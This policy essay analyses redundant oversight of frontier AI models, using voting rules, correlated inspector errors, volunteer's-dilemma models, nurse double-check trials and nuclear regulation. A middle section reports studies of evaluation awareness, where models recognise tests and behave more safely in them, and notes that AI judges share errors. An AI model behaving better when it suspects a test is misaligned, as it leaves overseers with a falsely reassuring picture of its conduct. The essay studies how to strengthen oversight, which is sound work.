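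If 10 of 100 releases break a rule, the veto stops practically all 10, along with about 24 of the 90 sound ones. The two-of-three rule stops nine of the 10 and only two or three sound ones. A single inspector would stop fewer of the releases that break the rule and more of the sound ones. The veto makes sense where a miss could be catastrophic, for instance where a model might help someone make a biological weapon, but it would block too many sound releases to be worth using for a rule about paperwork.

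Shared misses weaken the case for a veto. If a quarter of misses are shared, the veto's miss rate rises from 0.8% to 5.3%, while the two-of-three rule's rises only from 10.4% to about 11%. The veto still misses less, but the public gets much less protection from it while the developer faces the same 27% false alarm rate.

Frequent false alarms can also make people ignore real ones. In 1989 the pilot of a British Midland 737 shut down the wrong engine and the plane crashed near Kegworth, killing 47 people. Gauges had indicated the mistake, but Downer notes that the pilot disregarded them because that type of gauge was known to be unreliable.

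Extra checks can also introduce new dangers. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine, where each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing and a tenth of failures are explosions that destroy the plane. With two engines, the chance of disaster is about 2.8%. With four, it rises to 3.9% because there are more engines to explode. Boeing has made this argument, with far smaller probabilities, for giving its 777 only two engines. Similarly, each extra tester who holds an AI model without its safeguards adds a risk that the model will be stolen.

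No fixed voting rule exists for frontier models. In the United States and Britain, the developer normally hears the objections and then decides how many are enough. It could require objections from all three overseers after seeing that only two had objected.

### What AI inspectors have in common

The calculations above depend on the auditors being independent of one another. Money and contracts determine whether auditors are independent of the developer. That independence matters for honesty, but even three honest auditors may not be independent of one another.

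Most inspectors start from documents that the developer supplies. If an incident log leaves out an incident, CAISI, METR and the EU AI Office could all read the log carefully and still miss it. Inspectors may also run the same tests. In early 2025 the data company Scale AI announced a partnership with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. According to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, developers could test a model once and share the results with a network of government institutes. This saves a great deal of work, but ten governments that read the same result are relying on a single check. Several of the 2026 incidents also involved the same testing contractor.

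The specialists know each other too. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told NPR that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard, thinks this is hard to avoid because anyone with the necessary expertise will probably have met the people they inspect. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophes. Even honest evaluators may look for the same dangers if they learned the subject from the same colleagues.

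Finally, testers often ask a language model to read evaluation transcripts and flag bad behaviour, because a single evaluation can produce thousands of pages. These AI judges make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often if they were accurate models or came from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. Using a judge from a different company may not solve the problem, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors across companies and even between two different kinds of judge.

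Developers also rely on these tools. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a commentary on Anthropic's safety report for that model, complains that most of the report is Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision. An outside auditor who also used Claude to read the transcripts would repeat some of the developer's work without correcting its mistakes.

### Models that recognise a test

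The most worrying thing inspectors have in common is that they all test the same model. If the model can distinguish tests from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and behaves better in tests as a result, every inspector may get the same misleadingly good impression.

Current models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, a study with two authors from UK AISI, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 records of tests from 333 records of real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest closed model from each of three developers did better than its predecessors. However, the researchers asked the models directly, so the results don't show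 whether a model would notice a test unprompted or act on it.

In January 2026 this problem affected two inspectors of one model. Apollo Research found no extreme misbehaviour in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, but declined to give a formal assessment because the model so often said it might be in a test. Anthropic published Apollo's explanation alongside results from UK AISI, which had tested whether the model would sabotage safety research and warned that evaluation awareness complicated its findings. A third team using similar tests would probably have faced the same difficulty.

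It is less clear how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. *SayDo* (2026) tested models controlling simulated robots in hazardous tasks. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it seemed to suspect a test and 39% of the others. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, since some tasks could be both easier to recognise as tests and easier to do safely. In one episode the model reasoned that it was probably in a test and that refusing might be the right answer, but it still took the dangerous action.

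*Value Leakage* (2026) gives better evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers changed only what they told the models. Adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the measured bias in almost all the models. In 2025, Anthropic tried the reverse by suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to recognise tests. This made the model more likely to take harmful actions in some cases, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026).

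Other results point the other way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that saying they are in a test has little effect on what reasoning models do. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak connection between detecting a test and behaving differently, though it studied the behaviour in depth in just one model. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR there is now fairly strong evidence that current AIs aren't gaming their tasks to pursue a long-term goal.

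Inspectors can't reliably tell whether a model has detected a test by reading its written reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) found that 11 of 15 models mentioned being in a test less than 5% of the time in every condition. However, models can detect a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found internal signals that distinguished tests from real conversations in all six open models they examined. At least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign of this, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers would. Both this study and *Value Leakage* used GPT-5.4 to read the answers, so flaws in its readings could affect both.

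The difference between how a model behaves in tests and in use could be small for most models today. But where researchers find a difference, the model usually behaves better in the test, so inspectors would tend to underestimate how often it misbehaves. If three teams all measured a misbehavior rate of 24% when the true rate was 39%, their agreement would make the wrong number look more certain.

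### Which differences help most?

Aircraft can measure their altitude by air pressure, by radar and by satellite. Engineers call this functional diversity. A blocked pressure sensor has no effect on the radar, so agreement between the two is better evidence that the reading is correct than agreement between two pressure sensors. For AI, the equivalent is to give inspectors different kinds of evidence.

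A cloud provider's billing records, for example, could reveal a training run missing from the developer's own account, because the developer doesn't write them. Records of a model's behaviour in ordinary use are useful even if the model can recognise tests, so a cloud provider that hosts the model, or an embedded evaluator who can read the developer's internal logs, could notice what all the pre-release testers missed. Someone with access to a model's internal workings can also suppress its recognition of tests and see whether its behaviour changes. Li and colleagues note that outside researchers can't do this with closed frontier models.

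Another check is also more likely to catch what earlier ones missed if the evaluator has a different mandate. CAISI can use classified knowledge of real attacks that a private auditor lacks. The EU AI Office can demand documents that a developer would leave out of a voluntary audit. An auditor the developer didn't choose has less reason than a chosen one to avoid awkward questions.

A second inspector who misses more violations can be the better addition if those misses are independent of the first inspector's. Suppose the first inspector misses 20% of violations. Adding a second who also misses 20% would leave about 11% undetected if half of each inspector's misses have a shared cause and the rest are independent. Adding one who misses 40%, all independently of the first, would leave only 8%. A cloud provider with a partial but separate view might therefore add more than another excellent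 team running the same tests.

But inputs that look separate can still be connected. Downer gives the example of temperature and pressure, which tend to reach extremes together. At a frontier developer, the test access, the internal logs and the list of people to interview may all come from the same office. Access can also depend on a single decision, as the White House's request about UK AISI showed.

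### Why hardly anyone has measured this

Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the nuclear industry with leading the work on such failures since a 1975 study of reactor safety. Nuclear engineers estimate β and other numbers in their models from a database of components that failed from a shared cause, kept by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Idaho National Laboratory. No comparable public record seems to exist for AI inspectors.

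Shared misses are hard to measure, partly because a violation everyone misses doesn't appear in anyone's report. Inspectors also see different versions of a model at different times, so a disagreement between them may reflect a change in the model. Many inspectors, including CAISSI, now publish little. Even if they published everything, there would be too few cases to tell how often their misses overlap. If outsiders somehow learned about 20 real violations, and three inspectors shared a quarter of their misses, there would still be a one-in-three chance that none of the 20 had got past all three, in which case the inspectors would look independent.

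Planting faults would be a more practical way to find out. Researchers already train models with hidden objectives or behaviours to study them, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes. Someone could give 100 such models to three inspection teams that weren't allowed to share findings, and count how many models got past all three. If each team missed 20% and their misses were independent, about one model would get through. If a quarter of each team's misses were common to all three, about five would. That difference would be large enough to notice. However, planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, and the test wouldn't measure how well the teams would do against a developer that was hiding something.

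## Do inspectors do less when others share the duty?

The arithmetic for adding inspectors assumes that each works as hard alongside others as it would alone. In 2004 the political scientist Scott Sagan challenged that assumption in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, an article about the rush to hire guards for American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He warned that more guards could leave the sites less secure.

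### Guards who rely on other guards

Unlike spare parts in a machine, people can become less reliable because they expect others to cover for them. Sagan calls this "social shirking" in a passage that Farnam Street reproduces. In his example, one guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard is assumed to lower everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards would then stop 84% of attacks, four would stop 76%, and six would stop none.

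Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that no public data supported the 15 points. If each new guard instead multiplies the others' effectiveness by 0.85, five guards stop about 92% of attacks, and adding more lowers that share only slowly. If the multiplier is 0.95, a large force stops nearly all attacks. Bunn finds this kind of model more plausible, since many sites employ large guard forces and presumably wouldn't if guards became useless once there were six of them.

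He suggested settling the question with the mock attacks that American nuclear facilities already stage. But the guards know when a mock attack is happening, so they probably shirk less than usual. Planting faults in AI models to test inspectors would have the same weakness if the inspectors knew about it.

Sagan also worried that people running a dangerous operation would take more risks because they had protection. He cites research finding that childproof aspirin caps led to more poisonings because parents left the bottles out. His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986. A joint in its booster rocket had two rubber seals, so that the second would hold if the first leaked. The night before the launch, engineers at the contractor, Morton Thiokol, worried about the cold's effect on the first seal, and four senior managers supported a delay. The managers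 changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second seal, but the cold had weakened both.

Others have blamed pressure to launch or NASA's procedures for accepting risk, so the case illustrates Sagan's idea but doesn't prove it. An AI developer could similarly cut its own testing because it expects government evaluators and METR to test the model. But if three inspectors share a quarter of their misses, 5.3% of violations get past them, compared with 20% for one inspector. The developer would have to commit nearly four times as many violations to cancel the benefit of the two extra inspectors.

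Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* presents a computer simulation of Sagan's ideas. Shirking wasted some of the extra guards, but neither shirking nor extra risk-taking reduced security by itself. Security fell only when a larger force gave attackers more chances to plant their own people in it. These results depend on the simulation's equations, but they suggest that shirking alone may limit what another inspector adds without making oversight worse.

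### A model of shared duty

When several neighbours smell gas, any one of them can solve the problem by reporting it, but each would rather somebody else took the trouble. If nobody does, they all suffer. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) analysed games of this kind and connected them with the "diffusion of responsibility" that psychologists Darley and Latané described in 1968.

Inspectors can be in a similar position. Suppose an AI model breaks a safety rule, and each inspector values having the violation caught at 10, whoever catches it. Checking uses resources that an inspector values at 3, and has an 80% chance of finding the violation. An inspector working alone will check, because an 80% chance of 10 is worth 8, which is more than 3.

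With *n* inspectors, a check makes a difference only if the other *n* − 1 all miss the violation. If each of them checks with probability *q*, each finds the violation with probability 0.8*q*, and the chance that they all miss it is (1 − 0.8*q*)ⁿ⁻¹. In equilibrium, checking must be worth exactly what it costs:

8(1 − 0.8*q*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 3

Everyone would check more if checking were worth more than 3, and less if it were worth less than 3. With two inspectors, each one's chance of missing the violation, 1 − 0.8*q*, is 0.375, so each checks 78% of the time (*q* = 0.78). Both miss the violation 14.1% of the time (0.375²), so at least one catches it 85.9% of the time.

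| Inspectors | How often each checks | Violations caught | Caught if everyone always checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 78% | 85.9% | 96.0% |
| 3 | 48% | 77.0% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 27% | 70.7% | 99.97% |

Two inspectors are more likely than one to catch a violation, but three are less likely than one. The equation fixes the chance that all the *other* inspectors miss the violation at 3/8, or 37.5%, however many there are. Only the remaining inspector's effort lowers the overall miss rate below 37.5%, and that effort shrinks as the group grows. With a very large group, the chance of detection would fall to about 62.5%.

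The model assumes that the inspectors are identical, make independent mistakes, and each choose to check fully or not at all without knowing what the others will do. It also assumes that every release contains a violation. If only one in ten did, a catch would have to be worth 100 to give the same results.

In another equilibrium, one inspector always checks and the rest never do. A second check would raise detection from 80% to 96%, which is worth 1.6 to the inspector who makes it, but the check costs that inspector 3. This arrangement catches more violations than three or five inspectors who all check some of the time, but the inspectors need to know which of them is responsible for checking. *Heterogeneous Groups Overcome the Diffusion of Responsibility Problem in the Volunteer’s Dilemma* reports that when one member of a group can act at a lower cost than the others, groups settle on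 that member.

People don't follow the model closely. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I’ll do it*, had people play the volunteer's dilemma once, in groups of three to about 100. Their willingness to volunteer didn't fall steadily as the groups grew, and a higher cost discouraged volunteers only in the smallest groups. The percentages in the table are therefore poor predictions of what AI inspectors will do, though inspectors do have an incentive to leave the work to others.

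#### When inspectors can choose how hard to work

Inspectors can usually choose how much of a job to do. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) models a team whose members each decide how carefully to look for an error and all receive the same punishment if the team misses it. Each new member makes the others less careful, but the team as a whole can become better or worse at catching the error.

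If each hour of work halves an inspector's chance of missing the error, the team in Cheng's model works the same total hours whatever its size, and a new member changes only how many hours each person works. If each further halving takes longer than the last, dividing the work among more people reduces misses. But if the first hours are the least productive, because an inspector has to learn how a company works before finding anything, one inspector does better than several. Frontier developers have complicated internal systems, so this could be a serious argument against many small audit teams.

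#### When inspectors want different things

Ting's *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) models a politician choosing how many agencies to give a task when the agencies may not share her goals. Extra agencies can help her if none of them shares her goals. They help less if even one roughly agrees with her, and several may then achieve less than one because each is tempted to leave the work to the others. She may also not need a second agency if she can take the task away from the first.

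A government therefore has a better reason to add an evaluator if it considers every existing one too friendly to AI companies than if it already trusts one of them.

### Making each inspector answer for its own misses

A government could punish all the inspectors when a violation gets past everyone, but this would only partly solve the problem. If each inspector in the example lost a further 10, two inspectors would always check, catching 96% of violations. Three would catch 91.9% and five 87.7%. The share caught would still fall as inspectors were added, because each could hope that another would prevent the punishment.

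A penalty works better if it doesn't depend on what other inspectors do. Suppose an inspector that skips a check has to pay whenever the check would have found the violation, even if another inspector found it. The check would have found it 80% of the time, so a penalty of 3.75 costs 3 on average (0.8 × 3.75), the same as checking. A penalty of 3.75 or more therefore gives every inspector a reason to check, however many others there are and whatever they do. Three inspectors would then catch 99.2% of violations.

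It is hard to know what a skipped check would have found. A government could instead penalise an inspector for every violation it missed and create the same incentive. But a diligent inspector would still miss one violation in five and lose 0.75 on average through bad luck. It might also start objecting to everything, as banks report too many transactions when fines are too high. Repeating a random sample of checks, as the researchers did with Gujarat's pollution auditors, would be fairer because it would show what a careful inspector should have found.

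Penalties can also distort the work. In *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight*, Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007) modelled a government agency whose overseer can see only some of its effort. Oversight can improve the agency's work, but the agency puts too much effort into what the overseer can see and too little into the rest. An AI auditor might similarly run more standard tests and write a longer report, but spend less time on a strange log entry that would probably lead nowhere.

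### What happens when two nurses check a medicine

Hospitals have used double checks for decades. Many require two nurses to verify a medicine before a patient receives it, and researchers can count the errors that remain.

Patient Safety Solutions' *More Caution on Double Checks* (2020) describes a study by Westbrook and colleagues in a children's hospital, where observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had received a second check compared the observations with the patients' records. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of the doses, meaning the second nurse had to reach a conclusion without hearing the first nurse's answer.

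Nurses double-checked more than 90% of the doses that required it, but only 36 of those checks, or 1%, were independent. In almost all the others, one nurse told the other something that could influence the result, such as the name of the drug. The researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error. The required second check made no measurable difference to the error rate, which was 72 per 100 double-checked doses and 71 per 100 other doses.

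However, second checks that nurses chose to make seemed to help. Where double-checking was optional, double-checked doses had 29 errors per 100 and other doses had 37 per 100. These checks were hardly ever independent either. Nurses may have asked for help when they had a specific doubt, or double-checked when they had more time and would have made fewer errors anyway. Patient Safety Solutions objects that the hospital required so many double checks that nurses probably stopped taking them seriously, and recommends reserving them for a few dangerous medicines.

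The wider research on double-checking is surprisingly limited for such a common practice. Koyama and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) and rated three as good. One of the three found fewer errors with double checks, one found no difference, and the third measured only whether nurses followed the policy. Across all 13, nurses carried out between 52% and 97% of the checks they were supposed to make. Only three studies reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from non-independent ones, and none examined whether double-checking reduced harm to patients.

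#### Two randomised trials

In a 2018 trial by Douglass and colleagues, emergency nurses treated a simulated patient in a scenario with planted errors. When nurses worked alone, 9% noticed a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight, compared with 33% when a second nurse checked. For a vial of the wrong medicine, the figures were 54% and 100%. A colleague's presence seemed to encourage nurses to raise doubts they would otherwise have dismissed. But some second nurses, who tended to be older and more experienced, talked the first nurse out of a justified concern. A small AI auditor could similarly drop a concern because a government evaluator with access to classified evidence disagrees.

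A trial published in March 2026, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, tested independence more directly. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals took part in simulations with 640 chances to detect an error. Each nurse worked under both single checking and independent double checking, in random order. Nurses found 66.3% of errors with a single check and 77.7% with two independent checks.

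That improvement is smaller than two independent checks should give. A single check missed 33.7% of errors, so two checks with independent misses and full effort should have missed about 11.4% (0.337²) and found 88.6%. Some errors were probably hard for everybody, which would explain part of the shortfall. The trial also produced evidence of "social loafing", in which people do worse because they are working with someone else. Nurses with less than five years' experience found 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Double-checking didn't significantly help this group, but it raised the share of errors found by experienced nurses from 63.2% to 82.5%.

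#### Reasons other than laziness

Some of the nurses' failures had causes other than loafing. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medicine rooms and the lack of a second nurse all hindered double-checking. Some nurses also considered the risk too low to justify a check. AI evaluators who get ten days with a model may likewise rely on someone else's results because they have no time to produce their own.

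Second checkers can catch many more errors when they have a specific task. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* describes a simulation in which the second nurse had to notice that a medicine was for the wrong patient. Nurses caught 15% of these errors with an ordinary checklist and 80% when the checklist included a specific instruction to verify the patient's identity. A second auditor of an AI developer might also do better if told to compare the developer's training records with its computing bills than if told to review its safety work.

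ISMP's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* says good studies are scarce but still favours using double checks selectively. That seems about right, because the evidence supports a second check where the checker is competent, works separately and knows what to look for, but gives very little support to requiring a second signature on everything.

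### Could inspectors push each other to work harder?

The volunteer's dilemma assumes that inspectors don't care who catches a violation. But an evaluator that approves a model may be embarrassed if a rival finds a serious fault in it the next day.

Suppose this embarrassment lowers an inspector's payoff by 3.75 or more. If the others miss the violation, the inspector should check because its own catch is worth 8 on average. If one of the others finds it, the inspector should still check, because the embarrassment of skipping would lower its payoff by at least 3 on average. Adding inspectors then increases the pressure to check, because each one adds to the chance of exposure, and the government doesn't have to impose any penalty itself.

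The threat of repeat measurements may have had a similar effect on Gujarat's auditors. In medicine, 2 Minute Medicine's *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events* describes a randomised trial in which pairs of emergency doctors cross-checked each other. Adverse events fell significantly, mainly because of fewer near misses. The doctors may have worked harder because a colleague would see their decisions, or the colleague may just have caught their mistakes.

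Sharing a duty can also make people braver. Bunn cites interviews in which guards at some American nuclear plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned. He expected they would be much more likely to fight if they were part of a larger force. Similarly, an auditor may be more willing to publicly accuse a powerful developer if another auditor has seen the same evidence.

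Inspectors have reason to fear exposure only if they publish findings about the same thing in enough detail for outsiders to see a disagreement. But CAISI has stopped publishing its safety reports, and private auditors often examine different parts of a company. Being rejected by a developer for speaking out could also hurt an auditor more than embarrassment would. Competing on accuracy would make inspectors work harder, but competing for customers made New York's garages more lenient. AI auditors compete in both ways, and nobody has measured which affects them more.

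### Ways to divide the work

The American legal scholars Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi argued in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012) that governments can keep the benefits of overlapping agencies if they coordinate them well. They discuss ways to do this without merging the agencies: requirements to consult another agency, written agreements between agencies, joint rule-making and direction by the president.

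Written agreements are the easiest to arrange. The Commerce Department and the NSA could agree on which of them tests a model for hacking and which results they will share, without waiting for Congress. But courts generally can't enforce such agreements, and agencies can ignore them when staff or priorities change. An agreement that only promises cooperation would also let each agency assume the other was doing the test.

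Naming a lead inspector settles who goes first. In the example, it guarantees 80% detection, which is better than when three inspectors each hope the others will act. But all three checking could achieve 99.2%, so a lead is most useful where nobody can hold the other inspectors individually responsible. Different inspectors could lead on different risks, with a biology specialist examining biological weapons and an embedded auditor examining internal records. Someone would still need to be responsible for risks that no lead covered.

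American agencies may struggle to agree on which of them should lead. The policy writer Anton Leicht describes them fighting over control of AI policy, and warns that expertise built inside one department could go to waste if another wins. He would put that expertise in third-party organisations that can work for whichever agency wins. But these organisations would have little authority of their own, and he accepts that the government would need some expertise to oversee them.

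Joint teams let inspectors share evidence and question a developer once. The American environmental and road-safety agencies wrote joint rules that set related standards for car emissions and fuel economy. But members of a joint inspection team may repeat each other's conclusions instead of checking for themselves. They could write down their own conclusions before discussing them, which would preserve some independence with almost no extra work.

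Under mutual recognition, one inspector accepts another's result, as American and European regulators already do for many inspections of medicine factories. This arrangement saves the most work, but it reduces two checks to one and can let firms choose the most lenient inspector. UK AISI could reasonably accept American results on a routine test if it could see the methods and data and sometimes repeated the test itself.

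### Who should be able to block a release?

Even when the tests are divided up, someone still has to act on the results. In 2026 American lawmakers and AI companies proposed quite different plans for oversight. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares three of them, though Fathom itself campaigns for licensed verifiers.

| Proposal | Who examines the model | Who can block it | What CAISI decides |
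|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (GAAIA), a draft from June 2026 | An organisation licensed by CAISI | A court, at the request of a federal or state attorney general | What counts as safe enough |
| Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework | A qualified independent evaluator | The government, if the evaluator finds an unacceptable risk | What counts as safe enough |
| OpenAI's blueprint | An auditor retained by the developer | The developer, with the government in an advisory role | How to carry out the audit |

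Under GAAIA, the verifier would notify the US attorney general and the attorneys general of any states that had opted in. Any of them could go to court, but each could also wait for another to bring an expensive case against a rich company. This is the volunteer's dilemma again, now at the enforcement stage. Ting's model gives a reason to accept the risk, since state officials could still act if the federal government didn't want to enforce the law. The draft could reduce the waiting by requiring each official to respond to the notice in writing by a deadline.

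The court gives the developer a fair hearing and prevents officials from blocking a model on a whim. But a judge might need weeks to understand a dispute that the verifier considers urgent, while the model continues to run.

Anthropic's plan would be quicker if one official had the power to decide, and responsibility would be clear if the law named that official. But the administration has already restricted Anthropic's models for reasons other than a failed safety test, so a general power to block could become a political weapon. Requiring an outside evaluator's finding before any block would limit this risk, as long as the government couldn't choose an evaluator that would give it the answer it wanted.

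Under OpenAI's blueprint, the developer is clearly responsible because it keeps the release decision. The developer also loses the most money from a delay. Fathom calls this the weakest of the three plans, and its criticism is sound when it comes to blocking releases, because an adviser can't stop a developer that disagrees with its warning.

The FRONTIER Act would also use licensed verifiers. Leicht suggests that embedded auditors who see an "imminent risk of catastrophic harm", an idea he takes from the bill, should have the phone number of an official who can intervene. He would prefer a law, but doubts that Congress will pass one in time. In the meantime, he would rely on companies being unwilling to defy a call from the White House. That could work quickly in an emergency, but it would depend on which official took the auditor's call.

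### The case for one test instead of many

A developer that faces American, British and EU evaluators as well as several auditors could reasonably ask them to agree on one test. Repeated checks take up scarce experts' time, increase the risk of theft and can delay a useful product. Small developers would suffer most, since they have fewer staff to answer the same questions several times.

Duplicate checks cost money in other fields. In *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues studied partnerships between Chinese public bodies and private contractors. Administrative burden, particularly contractors' costs of complying with regulations, increased with bureaucratic redundancy, though not linearly. In the children's hospital, the second nurses spent an estimated 133 hours a day on double checks. This cost about A$2.7 million a year, with no measurable benefit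 where the checks were compulsory.

By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, three basic audits would cost at most about $1.8 million, so price is a weak objection to overlapping audits of frontier developers. Delay is a stronger objection, though inspectors could avoid much of it by working at the same time.

Whether another check is worthwhile depends mainly on how much harm it could prevent. Suppose each inspector always checks, finds 80% of violations at a cost of 3, and makes mistakes independently of the others. If catching a violation is worth 10 to the public, the first check is worth 8 and the second 1.6, so only the first is worth its cost. If catching it is worth 1,000, the second check is worth 160, the third 32 and the fourth 6.4, so all four are worth their cost, but a fifth, at about 1.3, is not. If inspectors tended to miss the same violations, every check after the first would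 be worth less, but the companies' argument for a single test would still be much stronger for a paperwork rule than for a risk of biological weapons.

A model's performance on a test also depends on the tools, memory and budget the evaluator gives it, according to OpenAI's advice on outside evaluations, which Fathom cites. Two teams that seem to be repeating a test may therefore find different things, and a single official test could miss a danger that appears only with better tools.

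Inspectors could spare developers much of the duplicated work by accepting one set of routine documents, in a common format, and one run of basic tests. Each inspector would still judge the evidence separately and could demand more. For the most serious risks, at least one inspector would run its own tests before seeing the others' results.

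## How has shared oversight worked in nuclear power and aviation?

American regulators of nuclear power and aircraft manufacturing share inspection work with the industries they regulate. Unlike CAISSI, these regulators can shut down a reactor or ground an aircraft. They have still missed faults that several inspectors had a chance to catch. Later investigations show in unusual detail who knew what.

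### Inspectors inside the plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations its own resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, and specialists from its regional offices and headquarters visit for particular inspections. The NRC can fine an operator, order it to make changes or suspend its licence. Operators paid for their inspectors through fees but couldn't choose them. In 2004, fees on the companies the NRC regulates supplied about $546 million of its $626 million budget, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, which investigates for Congress.

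Resident inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) see only part of what goes on at a nuclear plant. A plant's staff typically write several thousand reports a year about conditions that need attention, and the NRC concentrates on the equipment it considers most important to safety. It relies heavily on the operator to be truthful about the rest.

### An industry that inspects itself

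In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A panel set up by President Carter recommended that the industry create its own safety body, which became the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The title of political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 book, *Hostages of Each Other*, describes the companies' motive. A serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, so even well-run companies had a reason to worry about how others ran their plants.

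INPO inspects each site about every two years, and Oil & Gas Journal reports that an inspection lasts five or six weeks. The teams include experts from other nuclear companies, who know the work well and can bring good ideas back to their own companies. INPO then scores the plant from 1 to 5, with 1 the best. Chief executives hear the criticism in person, and Rees describes annual meetings where they learn how their plants compare with everyone else's. The industry's collective insurer also considers the score when setting a plant's premiums, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

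The public doesn't see the scores. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to keep INPO reports secret because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and didn't normally release them. Secrecy probably makes plant workers more candid with INPO's teams, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the teams are too lenient. Leniency is a reasonable worry because INPO's board consists entirely of nuclear executives, although its president told World Nuclear News that INPO cannot act as an advocate for the industry.

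INPO sometimes got results by itself. In its first 15 years it persuaded some companies to close plants or delay starting them until they had fixed specific problems. But it had criticised Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, for years and knew what was wrong with the managers, and the company didn't replace them until the NRC stepped in. In 1987 the NRC discovered control-room staff asleep on duty and ordered the plant to shut down, the only such order it had given an operating plant by 2004. INPO then wrote a scathing report on the company's management, after which the president resigned and the chairman retired early. Rees concludes that INPO's influence depends on the NRC's backing.

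### Did reactors become safer?

Reactors became more reliable. The typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the 2000s. Over the same period, reactors' actual output rose from about 56% of their maximum to about 90%.

It isn't possible to tell how much of this improvement came from INPO, resident inspectors or other changes, because every plant had both kinds of inspector and there are no plants without one to compare. Operators also improved their control rooms and training after Three Mile Island. Later, many states let electricity prices vary with the market, which gave companies more reason to keep their reactors running. In *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012), economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram linked this change, and the sale of many plants to specialist companies, to a 10% increase in operating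 performance.

The figures also measure reliability better than safety. A reactor can run for years without an unplanned shutdown while a dangerous fault gets worse, as happened at a plant in Ohio.

### The hole in the Davis-Besse reactor

In early March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel, which holds the nuclear fuel and hot water under high pressure. Water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked tube in the lid and dissolved more than six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless-steel lining less than a third of an inch thick. If the lining had burst and the emergency cooling had failed, the fuel would probably have melted. The NRC preliminarily estimated that the lid could have lasted another two to 13 months.

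The leak had gone on for at least four years. Workers cleaned acid off the building's air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Filters that normally lasted a month sometimes clogged in a day, and a laboratory found rust in them. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* examines why nobody connected these signs.

| Inspector | What it knew | What it assumed |
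|---|---|---|
| Plant engineers | The lid had rust-coloured acid deposits in 1996, 1998 and 2000 | The deposits were dry and therefore harmless, and came from leaking joints above the lid |
| Plant's quality auditors | A written report described the cleaning of the lid in 2000 | The report was accurate |
| Owners' group for this type of reactor | Its 1993 study warned that leaks through cracked tubes could corrode the lid | Each member would act on the study |
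| Resident inspectors | Water was leaking, steel was rusting somewhere and the lid had acid on it | The company understood the problem and would fix it |
| NRC regional office | Coolers and filters kept clogging | A good operator had given plausible explanations |
| NRC headquarters | Tubes were cracking at other plants, and wet acid could dissolve up to four inches of steel a year | Visual inspections would find a leak in time |

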